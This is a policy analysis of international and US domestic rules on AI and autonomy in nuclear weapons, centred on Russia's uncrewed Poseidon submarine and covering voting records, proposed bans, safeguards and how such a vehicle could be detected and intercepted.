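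The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and six voted against. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The reasons in the table come from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

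| State | Vote | Main reason | Earlier promise on nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command | 2022 joint paper, 2024 Blueprint, 2024 statement with China |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States | 2022 joint paper, 2024 Blueprint |
| France | Against | Same as the United States | 2022 joint paper, 2024 Blueprint |
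| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first | None |
| Israel | Against | None reported | None |
| North Korea | Against | None reported | None |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers | 2024 statement with the United States |
| India | Abstained | None reported | None |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text was too narrow and overlooked differences between states' command systems | 2024 Blueprint |

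Three countries therefore voted against a text that cites their own promises with approval. Their stated reason is at least consistent with the resolution, which mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament but not for early warning. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records similar doubts from Switzerland and Japan. Switzerland voted for the text but said it could have put more emphasis on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

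Egypt complained that the drafters had made the text much less ambitious and that the nuclear-armed states had rejected it anyway. The concessions may have won over some undecided countries, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the text.

American policy had also changed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States objected that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

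### Talks in 2026

The largest set of talks in 2026 concerned conventional weapons. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating actual rules, but the conference works by consensus, so any country could block the proposal. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. Even a strong accord might have left out nuclear weapons, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

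The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further on 4 December 2026, calling on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

The REAIM summits lost support. The organisers postponed the third one, according to SIPRI's yearbook, and when it met in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. China and the United States did not. During preparations for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of countries, warned in a paper that flawed design, biased data or misuse of AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons. The paper covers more ways AI could cause a nuclear war than the nuclear-armed states' own promises do.

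### A launch order followed by two days without control

Suppose a president orders a nuclear attack on a port, and officers release an unmanned submarine to carry it out. Nobody can contact the submarine after its release. It travels for two days, avoids enemy patrols by itself and explodes in the harbour. Poseidon could work this way if it has no recall link.

| Text | Does the launch comply? | Why |
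| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden-Xi statement | Yes | A person decided to use the weapon |
| 2024 Blueprint | Yes | People were involved in the decision |
| 2022 joint paper | Probably | People gave the order and released the weapon, but nobody controlled its evasion |
| UN resolution | Probably | No machine started the decision, but "oversight" is doubtful without contact |
| 2023 political declaration | Doubtful | It has no nuclear clause, but it asks for safeguards such as the ability to shut down a system that misbehaves |

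The 2022 paper is the hardest to interpret. Read literally, its phrase "critical to executing" covers avoiding a patrol, since the attack fails if the patrol sinks the submarine. It also covers steering a ballistic missile, which no person does either. Britain, France and the United States presumably do not think their own missiles break their promise, so they must mean that people control the order and the release. The submarine complies on that reading.

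Russia has not endorsed the political declaration, which may seem the strictest of these promises because its general section on safeguards applies to all military AI. Russia could also argue that a vehicle following fixed evasion rules does not use AI.

Under the promises, the decision is a single moment, but the submarine's journey takes two days. If the governments agree to a ceasefire after 20 hours, the explosion still follows from a human decision, even though the person who made it may want to reverse it. The promises also set no limit on how early someone may decide. If the president instead sent the submarine to wait off the port and attack after losing contact with home for a week, a government could claim that a person made the decision by approving that rule. Critics' best answer would come from the UN resolution, because the machine would arguably be initiating the decision when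 the week ran out.

States have discussed stricter standards for conventional weapons. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 UN report summarised governments' views that operators of autonomous weapons should be able to limit how long and where a weapon operates, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. The two-day launch would fail the last two of these standards. A state could therefore keep the published promises on nuclear use with a weapon that breaks a standard proposed for armed drones.

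Vaddi raised a similar case on ChinaTalk, in which a president approves one attack plan and autonomous weapons already near their targets then strike without separate approval for each weapon. He thought it was an open question whether the president's decision has to extend to every such weapon. He added that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

### Wording that would forbid the launch

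| Added rule | Does it forbid the two-day launch? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crew must be aboard | Yes | It also bans every nuclear missile unless the rule exempts short flights |
| A person must authorise the attack again before detonation | Yes, because the vehicle has no link | An enemy could stop the attack by destroying the transmitters |
| A person must be able to stop the weapon until it strikes | Yes, for the same reason | An enemy could try to imitate the stop signal |
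| The weapon may not choose its own target | No, because people chose the port | It does nothing about the loss of control |
| The weapon may not evade defences by itself | Yes | It also bans missiles that manoeuvre automatically |

A rule against autonomous choice of target would still be useful because it would forbid a vehicle from searching for an aircraft carrier and deciding which ship to attack, but it would not affect a weapon aimed at a city.

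A second authorisation would reduce the danger more than any other measure that does not require a crew. For example, the vehicle could slow down 420 nautical miles from the port, about six hours away at 70 knots, and listen for an order. If it received no valid order, it would disarm itself. In the ceasefire example, the attack would then stop even if Russia's leaders could not reach the vehicle, whereas with an ordinary recall link it would go ahead.

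Russia would probably reject a rule requiring a second authorisation. It wants Poseidon to guarantee retaliation, which would then depend on its leaders and at least one transmitter surviving two days of nuclear war. A rule that a person must be able to stop the weapon is easier to accept but weaker, because the attack would still go ahead if everyone who could stop it were dead.

Either rule would need to exempt ordinary missiles, and the six-hour limit that could serve in a treaty ban would work here too.

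### What Russia and China say

Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons, according to Su and colleagues. The closest is a December 2024 statement by General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the land-based missile force. He said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine tasks. Russian experts broadly agree that people should make the decision.

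This is some evidence that Russia does not want a computer to start a nuclear war, but the word "currently" does not rule out a later change. Karakaev's force also does not operate Poseidon; the navy does. Even if Russia kept to his view, it could still launch the two-day submarine.

Russia has consistently resisted international rules on the subject and has been less consistent in explaining its own. In the talks on conventional weapons, it has argued that it is inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or the "forms and degrees of human involvement". It also says that a framework for governing military AI would be premature while countries lack a common understanding of the issues. But countries could hardly reach that understanding without discussing what human control means.

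China has said more, but its wording keeps changing. According to Saalman, China supported human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, joined the statement on nuclear decisions in 2024, and went back to "relevant weapon systems" in an arms control white paper in November 2025. Saalman sees the return to the older phrase as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change.

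The older phrase, which refers to control over weapon systems, is vaguer about nuclear weapons but could cover more. Control over the decision ends when someone gives the order, but control over a weapon system might also include a submarine's two-day journey afterwards. Much depends on which systems China considers relevant, which it has not said. It has also never defined "human control". China abstained on the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which Russia and the United States opposed.

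### Are vague promises worth making?

The best argument for vague promises is that governments are willing to make them. China keeps its nuclear command secret and would probably not have signed a detailed text about it, but it did accept one sentence. If a Chinese or American general later proposed automating the launch decision, opponents could point to that sentence. Mennesson and Harjani take the nuclear states' opposition to the UN resolution as a sign that even non-binding texts create expectations, because states would otherwise have little reason to vote against one.

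Broad wording also leaves room for useful technology. McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to read the American promise as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, since AI could improve early warning and give a president better information. States can make a short promise about the launch decision without settling which of these uses are safe.

One objection to these promises is that the states making them have so far given up almost nothing. American defence officials could accept theirs easily because they had no plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The analysts Saltini and Pan, quoted by Su and colleagues, argue that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A state could comply with most of the texts by having an officer approve whatever a computer recommends, and the Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 showed how easily people fall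 into that habit.

The objection that these promises legitimise nuclear weapons is weaker. Nuclear-armed states already claim the right to use them, and the UN resolution avoids the problem by making its demand apply only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Egypt voted for the resolution even though it wanted a stronger disarmament text.

A vague promise to keep the launch decision human is therefore better than none, because it may make it harder for a state to automate that decision later. It could do some harm in the case of unmanned submarines, because Russia could adopt the Biden-Xi sentence, deploy Poseidon without a recall link and still say truthfully that people control its nuclear decisions.

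McGuire told ChinaTalk that he would "probably be comfortable" with a further rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because they may add too little to existing missiles and crewed aircraft to be worth the risk. He also said that Poseidon worries American officials because of the risk of accidents and escalation. His argument is persuasive for the United States, which has little use for such weapons, but it will be less so for a government that thinks its other nuclear forces may not survive.

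### SIPRI's proposals

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so states could ban them before anyone had to give one up. They suggest the ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because otherwise a state could claim its platform was conventional.

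Su and colleagues present the ban as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal", which is too optimistic. Elsewhere in the report, they assume that blanket bans on capabilities are unlikely because states want the military advantage. Covering platforms that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons would make agreement even harder, since it could affect large conventional drones that many armed forces want. The proposal also does not define "autonomous". Su and colleagues describe Poseidon as an autonomous vehicle, so they presumably mean to include it, but Russia could reply that people choose its target and order its release.

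Several of their other proposals would be easier to carry out:

- **A wider declaration.** Nuclear-armed states could bring back the clause that the United States dropped in 2023 and add principles on testing and reliability. The UN Security Council could then endorse their national statements.
- **A study of the risks.** A UN body could ask governments which uses of AI in nuclear forces they find most dangerous. Nuclear-armed states could also discuss which features of AI are destabilising.
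- **Safety standards at home.** Regulators could set stricter rules for AI in nuclear systems than for other military AI, as the European Union does for high-risk civilian uses, and require a way to shut it down.
- **Hotlines.** Pairs of rivals could set up a direct line for incidents involving AI, which might be especially useful to India and Pakistan.
- **Rules of conduct.** States could agree how AI-enabled forces should behave near one another, along the lines of the US-Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea.

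If a ban proved impossible, distance limits and hotline warnings would help most with unmanned submarines. Russia could agree to keep the submarines a certain distance from other countries' coasts and to use the hotline if it lost contact with one. A warning could stop the other government from mistaking a fault for an attack, although it would not bring the submarine back.

A shutdown mechanism would be more ambitious because it would need a communications link, which could be hacked. Russia would be more likely to accept such a mechanism for peacetime patrols than for a weapon already sent to retaliate.

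Su and colleagues do not think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is realistic. They would start with talks between pairs or small groups of states, and use meetings such as the REAIM summits to develop ideas. That advice looked more promising in October 2025, before China and the United States both declined to endorse the latest summit's declaration. Talks between two governments at least avoid the consensus rule that held up the Geneva conference, and they have already produced China's only promise specifically about nuclear decisions.

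## Rules a country can adopt for its own forces

A government can restrict its own nuclear forces without anyone else's consent. The United States has several rules meant to ensure that a human makes the decision to launch. But no published US rule clearly forbids sending a nuclear weapon on patrol without a crew, and a new administration could change most of these rules.

### From posture statements to law

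| Instrument | American example | Who can undo it | Effect on an uncrewed nuclear patrol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posture statement | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The next administration | Unclear |
| Military directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | The Pentagon | Requires human judgment but does not ban the patrol |
| Policy statement in a statute | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | Congress, though it sets no penalty for ignoring the statement | No ban |
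| Prohibition in permanent law | Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 | Congress | Would stop software from deciding to launch or detonate |
| Procurement choice | A bomber with or without a cockpit | The Air Force, at the cost of a redesign | Can make the patrol impossible |
| Hardware safeguard | A coded lock on a warhead | Engineers with time and access | Limits what a lost or stolen weapon can do |

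*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre 2024) quotes the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The promise the United States made with Britain and France in 2022 does not mention ending nuclear use. A government that has released a weapon it cannot call back has lost some of its power to stop a nuclear war, so the word "terminate" could count against a vehicle like Poseidon. But the same reading would apply to ballistic missiles, which also cannot be called back, and the review's drafters presumably did not intend that.

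Britain's defence AI strategy, also from 2022, promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Taken literally, "at all times" includes the weeks an unmanned weapon might spend on patrol.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the 2012 version, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles that lost contact with their operators could not choose new targets, but they could still attack a target that an operator had already selected. An unmanned nuclear-armed submarine that lost contact on its way to attack a port could therefore still destroy it.

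In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If the Pentagon gives up its own restraints, the law becomes the main limit on what it can do.

That law is weak so far. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from the online AGORA archive of AI laws, declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It does not forbid any system or withhold any money. It also covers only AI, so a vehicle that follows a few fixed rules might fall outside it.

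A 2023 bill would have gone further by using Congress's control of spending. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the bill's purpose as barring federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". A spending ban is a strong tool because American officials break the law if they spend money in ways Congress has forbidden. The bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors but never passed. Depp and Scharre point to a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" before strategic missile defences could fire.

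### The Senate's proposed ban

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in June 2026 as part of its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, the draft prohibits using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The rule largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed that mentioned launch but not detonation.

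Adding detonation matters for unmanned vehicles because an officer might launch one on patrol weeks before anyone decided to attack. The Coons-Reed wording would arguably let software make the decision to attack, since the launch was already over, but the committee's wording would not. Pentagon lawyers would still have to distinguish a decision to detonate from the automatic action of an ordinary fuze, which every nuclear warhead has.

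The Coons-Reed bill also contains design rules for autonomous weapons in general. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. Operators must also be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. An unmanned submarine that stayed out of radio contact for days could hardly meet the deactivation rule, so these provisions might restrict nuclear patrols more than the nuclear ban does.

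The bill would let the defence secretary waive its design rules for a weapon that nobody monitors continuously, if the secretary finds the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The waiver would not lift the nuclear ban, although Congress could do so with another statute.

Other senators have proposed different limits. A Senate bill (2026) by Kirsten Gillibrand treats nuclear command and control as a high-consequence use of AI, and Liang reports that it would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) would bar AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, on the ground that the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief".

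A ban along the lines of the Coons-Reed bill would stay in force without yearly renewal until Congress voted to change it, because the bill amends Title 10, the permanent body of American military law. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a rule against deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, which Congress had to renew each year from fiscal 2017 until the act for fiscal 2026 moved it into Title 10.

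The House's version of the 2027 act leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The ban will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted version includes it.

### The B-21 bomber

The B-21 is the first American nuclear bomber that could one day fly without a crew. The Air Force designed it to allow for this, but a spokeswoman said in 2022 that nobody had decided to use the option.

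The best-known statement about the B-21's nuclear role is General Robin Rand's 2016 remark about liking a "man in the loop". Depp and Scharre write that Rand said the B-21 would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons, but in the words they quote he only expressed a preference, beginning with "If you had to pin me down". They acknowledge that such views are not official policy.

Congress has already legislated on the B-21 bomber's nuclear role. The defence act for fiscal 2013 required the Air Force to certify the aircraft for nuclear weapons within two years of its entering service. The act for fiscal 2026 requires annual reports on costs and milestones and a plan for the bomber fleet through 2040. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a further report on the B-21's force structure and production. Congress could easily require one of these reports to state whether the Air Force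 plans any uncrewed nuclear missions.

A ban on uncrewed nuclear missions would change little in the near term. Crews could still fly the B-21 with nuclear bombs and cruise missiles, and the Air Force could still develop uncrewed flight for conventional missions. The ban would mainly limit how long nuclear-armed bombers could stay in the air. Keeping one bomber in the air for 30 days takes 18 flights of 40 hours, close to the longest that B-2 crews have flown, or nine flights of 80 hours without a crew. The United States has little need for the longer flights, since its submarines already provide a secure second strike, and in 1968 it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air after two serious crashes.

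A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft would matter more once the US Air Force had flown uncrewed B-21s on conventional missions for several years, because a commander might then propose adding nuclear weapons as a small extra step. If the ban were already in place, that step would require a change of national policy. The rule should also say what the crew must be able to do, because a simple requirement to have someone aboard could be met by one pilot who could neither turn the aircraft round nor disable its weapons.

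An adversary could not tell from the outside whether a B-21 had a crew. If uncrewed B-21s flew conventional missions near Russia during a crisis, Russian officers might doubt the American promise. The United States could reduce this problem by keeping uncrewed B-21s away from bases that store nuclear weapons.

### Locks, return rules and timers

If a state did send out an unmanned nuclear weapon, it could build in safeguards that work without a crew. These can make an accidental or unauthorised explosion much less likely, but they cannot keep the vehicle under control.

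| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coded lock on the warhead | A nuclear explosion set off by someone without the code | Capture of the warhead, or an attack after someone has entered the code |
| Return on loss of contact | An endless patrol with nobody in charge | A navigation error on the way home, or another state mistaking the return for an attack |
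| Disarming after a time limit | A strike long after the owner has lost control | A strike before the time runs out, or pollution from the reactor and warhead |

**Coded locks.** The United States began fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, starting with those in Europe. The warhead cannot arm until it receives the right code, and later models shut down after too many wrong attempts. On an unmanned vehicle, the difficulty is deciding when to enter the code. If officers enter it before release, the lock is open for the whole journey. If leaders send it later, the vehicle needs a communications link, and losing it would prevent retaliation.

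A lock also doesn't prevent an accident from scattering the radioactive material inside a warhead. When an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over farmland, without a nuclear explosion.

**Return on loss of contact.** Many drones are already programmed to return to base if they lose contact, but this sometimes fails. Depp and Scharre describe a small US Army drone that lost contact in southern Arizona in 2017 and ended up near Denver, more than 600 miles away. A rival could also exploit the rule by jamming communications. If that sent every vehicle home, the rival would have cleared the patrol area without firing a shot, and the vehicles might return to bases it was about to attack.

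**Disarming after a time limit.** An unmanned nuclear weapon could disable its warhead if it received no valid message for a set time. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines set a precedent for this. It allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and it required torpedoes to become harmless once they missed.

The time limit involves a trade-off. Suppose a vehicle on a 60-day patrol listens for a message every six hours, and faults or bad conditions make it miss 5 percent of the messages at random. The schedule and failure rate are invented.

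| Missed messages in a row before it disarms | Time since last contact | Chance of disarming a healthy vehicle during the patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 hours | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 12 hours | 44% |
| 3 | 18 hours | 2.8% |
| 4 | 24 hours | 0.14% |

Waiting for four missed messages makes needless shutdowns rare, but it leaves the weapon armed for a day after contact ends, long enough to travel 720 nautical miles at 30 knots. In wartime the failures would not be random, because an enemy that destroyed the transmitters would stop all the messages at once. Every vehicle at sea would then disarm within a day. That risk is acceptable in peacetime, but a state that built such weapons to guarantee retaliation would probably want to switch the timer off in a crisis, when an accident could do the most harm.

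### The case for keeping crews

Velez-Green opposed uncrewed nuclear bombers in a 2016 article, and his later paper with Horowitz and colleagues explains the danger of having nobody aboard to disconnect a hacked or faulty system. A crew can also notice that an order makes no sense or that the aircraft has strayed off course. A state with secure submarines would give up both protections for a modest gain in endurance.

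Crews make serious mistakes too. In August 2007 an American B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wing, and nobody aboard knew the warheads were real. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. But those machines work in conditions engineers understand well, usually with trained people close at hand. An uncrewed bomber in a nuclear crisis would have neither advantage. The 2007 flight is a good reason to improve checks on the ground, but little reason to remove the crew.

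Depp and Scharre want the United States to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on "recoverable" uncrewed platforms, ones that can return. They distinguish launching a missile, which is a decision to attack, from sending out a drone, which may not be. Their rule would not cover missiles, and it would give weapons designers clear guidance. They also hope that explaining the danger publicly would discourage other countries from building such drones. They note that the United States has set an example before by promising not to conduct anti-satellite tests that create debris.

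The rule as worded would not cover Poseidon, which is not meant to come back, so Russia could adopt the rule without giving up Poseidon. The six-hour endurance limit that could serve in a treaty would work better here too, because the United States could promise to observe it and still keep its missiles.

A country's promise to restrain its own forces may have little effect on its rivals. After the United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, dozens of countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not. An American promise on nuclear drones would still have some value even if it restrained only the United States and countries that have not yet started such programmes.

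### An American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued for automating more of the US response. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, says that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are leaving a president less time to recognise an attack and respond. An enemy might hope to kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack and direct American forces fast enough to respond.

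The worry about time is reasonable, and under the proposal people would still choose the responses in advance. But a president choosing in advance cannot know what the attack will look like or whether the warning is real. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that did not exist. Officers realized something was wrong partly because the sensors were reporting no attack. Designers could program that check into an automated system, but they would also have to anticipate faults that nobody had yet seen.

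The proposal's emphasis on speed makes it riskier than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter was meant to wait for signs of nuclear explosions, while a system meant to respond before the missiles landed would have to rely on warning alone.

Depp and Scharre answer that the United States should meet new threats by strengthening its second strike. This is the better solution because leaders do not have to decide within minutes whether to use missile submarines at sea. An enemy that destroyed Washington would still face retaliation as long as someone with authority to order it survived and could contact the submarines. Protecting leaders and communications better would therefore solve most of the problem. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre when the article appeared, also opposed automating nuclear command, which he described as the one area where he would pause before using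 AI.

An automated response system would appear to break the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human in the loop, though supporters of such a system could argue that a president's advance instructions meet that requirement. Depp and Scharre want to close this loophole with an explicit commitment against standing launch orders that depend on an algorithm. The Senate draft's ban on using autonomy to decide on a launch would probably close it too.

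### When one-sided restraint is returned

The best example of a rival matching restraint without a treaty dates from 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. Under these promises, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service within a few years.

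Gorbachev had good reasons to do what Bush asked. A failed coup in August 1991 had shown that the Soviet state might break up, and both governments feared losing track of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. Short-range weapons had also lost much of their value to the United States, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and many of the American ones could have hit only countries that were now friendly.

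Restraint had failed a few years earlier in less favourable conditions. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to continue testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

An American promise to keep crews on nuclear bombers looks more like the test moratorium than the 1991 initiatives. Russia has spent decades on Poseidon and has no urgent reason to give it up. It also would not see the promise as much of a concession, because the United States has never planned to fly nuclear bombers without crews.

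A narrower exchange might have a better chance. If the United States promised never to fly a nuclear-armed B-21 without a crew, Russia could promise to keep every Poseidon aboard its carrier submarine in peacetime. Russia would give up little by agreeing, since its leaders have reason to fear losing a nuclear weapon at sea. The promise would rule out the long unattended patrols that carry the greatest risk of an accident.

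The 1991 initiatives also show the weakness of such exchanges. They included no inspections, so when American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises about short-range weapons for its ground forces, the two governments had no good way to settle the dispute.

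## Detecting, tracking and stopping an unmanned nuclear submarine

Allied navies could probably hear a Poseidon travelling at full speed, but they may have no weapon that can reliably stop it. A slow one would be easier to catch but much harder to find. A navy that found one in peacetime would also have to decide whether it could interfere with a Russian nuclear weapon without starting a war.

### Watching the port and following the carrier

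Poseidons are easiest to find before their carrier submarine releases them. Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, has a special port facility for the weapon, and satellite images can show when a large submarine has left its pier. The day after the submarine Khabarovsk first sailed in August 2026, Nilsen published a photograph of it taken from social media.

Seeing a submarine leave port does not show what it is carrying. Belgorod is especially ambiguous because it also serves as a mother ship for GUGI, Russia's deep-sea research directorate. In *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs* (Allison, 2026), General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, says GUGI's real purpose is to destroy cables and pipelines. An allied officer who saw Belgorod leave would not know whether it was going to test a nuclear weapon, practise cutting a cable or do both.

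Aircraft can watch the waters outside the port, and Norway has recently made this easier. Since the 1950s it had barred allied aircraft from flying east of Hammerfest or using its bases for missions towards the Kola Peninsula, home of Russia's Northern Fleet, because it wanted to avoid provoking Russia (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Britiske fly spionerte på russiske baser fra Norge* ["British aircraft spied on Russian bases from Norway"]). In August 2026 a British RC-135, which intercepts radio and radar signals, flew from Ørland air base, and a P-8 submarine hunter flew from Evenes (Nilsen 2026, *Norway softens self-imposed restrictions on allied surveillance aircraft monitoring Russia's nuclear fleet*). Swedish aircraft joined British and American ones in September (Nilsen, *British, Swedish and American reconnaissance aircraft monitor Kola Peninsula on Tuesday*). On 14 October at least four NATO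 surveillance aircraft were near Kola while Russia closed growing areas of the Barents and White Seas to civilian traffic (Nilsen 2026, *NATO maintains intensive surveillance amid Russian Arctic training and weapons testing*).

Once the carrier dives, the defender has to follow it. Western attack submarines have trailed Russian ones since the 1960s, staying close enough to sink them at the start of a war before they can fire. H. I. Sutton, in *Killing KANYON*, thinks trailing still has some value against Poseidon carriers, but notes that Russian submarines are getting quieter and NATO has too few of its own. Jenkins said in August 2026 that the allies were "struggling to contain" very capable Russian submarines. The trail must also be nearly continuous, because a carrier that slips away for a few hours can release all its weapons. The pursuers then have six small targets instead of one large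 one, and sinking the carrier no longer stops the attack.

Northern surveillance will not help much with Khabarovsk after it moves to the Pacific Fleet. A submarine leaving Kamchatka soon reaches deep, open ocean, and the United States and Japan would have to do most of the watching.

### Hearing and identifying the vehicle

Poseidon should be noisy at high speed. In an article from soon after the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, reprinted by Warrior Maven, former US submarine officer Bryan Clark expected it to be at least as loud as a submarine, because it has a reactor and steam turbine but no room for the mountings that submarines use to quiet their machinery. He thought the US Navy could look for Poseidon with existing systems, including SOSUS, the network of seabed microphones it began laying in the 1950s.

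Water rushing past the hull adds more noise. In simple theory, the power of some kinds of flow noise rises with about the sixth power of speed, so a vehicle would produce about 160 times as much of it at 70 knots as at 30. A fast propeller also lowers the pressure around its blades until the water boils into bubbles, which collapse loudly.

Depth suppresses the bubbles that form at the propeller, because the pressure at 1,000 metres is about 100 times that at the surface. But it does not silence the turbine, and it may make the submarine easier to hear from far away. The ocean traps sound at the depth where sound travels slowest, which is around 1,000 metres in much of the Atlantic, so noise made there carries unusually far. The main advantage of depth is that few weapons can reach a submarine there.

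*Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that sensors can detect a submarine from tens to thousands of kilometres away, depending partly on ocean conditions. Detecting a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots from 50 kilometres away would give 23 minutes' warning, while detecting it from 1,000 kilometres away would give nearly eight hours.

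Navies can combine several kinds of sensor. Fixed microphones can listen for years but leave gaps that an enemy may learn. Mobile drones can fill those gaps, and some carry active sonar, which sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Crewed submarines rarely use active sonar because the pulse gives away their position, but using it on a drone puts no crew at risk. CSIS describes an American drone of this kind, SHARK, and a set of "drop and forget" listening devices called TRAPS.

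A slow Poseidon would be much harder to hear. Baker points out that slow drones produce little Doppler shift, the change in pitch that helps a listener pick out a moving object from the background. If Poseidon waited on the seabed with its reactor shut down, microphones would be almost useless. Searchers would have to map the bottom with active sonar and inspect every object of about the right size. If each search drone moved at 4 knots and scanned a strip 400 metres wide, a hundred of them would need about a week to cover a semicircle of sea reaching 100 nautical miles from a port, not counting time spent inspecting objects.

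An unmanned nuclear submarine is easy to identify when it travels fast. A Hertie School brief gives speeds of about 25 knots for American attack submarines and 50 for ordinary torpedoes, so a large object crossing an ocean at 70 knots would almost certainly be an unmanned nuclear submarine. At 10 knots, it could also be a crewed submarine or a large military drone.

### The geometry of an interception

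A vehicle travelling at 70 knots will reach a harbour about 86 minutes after an acoustic sensor detects it 100 nautical miles away. In that time the defenders have to identify the vehicle, decide to attack and get a weapon into its path.

They cannot chase it from behind, because it is faster than most torpedoes. Even an interceptor ahead of it may be too far to one side. Call the interceptor's speed 55 knots, and let θ be the angle between the vehicle's course and a line drawn from the vehicle to the interceptor. If they meet after t hours, the vehicle has travelled 70t miles and the interceptor 55t. These distances are two sides of a triangle, so the law of sines gives

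sin φ = (70/55) sin θ,

where φ is the triangle's angle at the interceptor's starting point. A sine cannot exceed 1, so sin θ can be at most 55/70, and θ at most arcsin(55/70), or about 52 degrees. Interceptors outside that angle on either side of the vehicle's course will miss it however far they can run. Against a vehicle at 30 knots there is no such limit, because the interceptor is faster.

The table assumes that an interceptor leaves the harbour at 55 knots and heads straight for a vehicle first heard 100 nautical miles out.

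| Delay before the interceptor leaves | Meeting point, vehicle at 70 knots | Meeting point, vehicle at 30 knots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44 nautical miles from harbour | 65 nautical miles |
| 30 minutes | 29 nautical miles | 55 nautical miles |
| 60 minutes | 13 nautical miles | 45 nautical miles |

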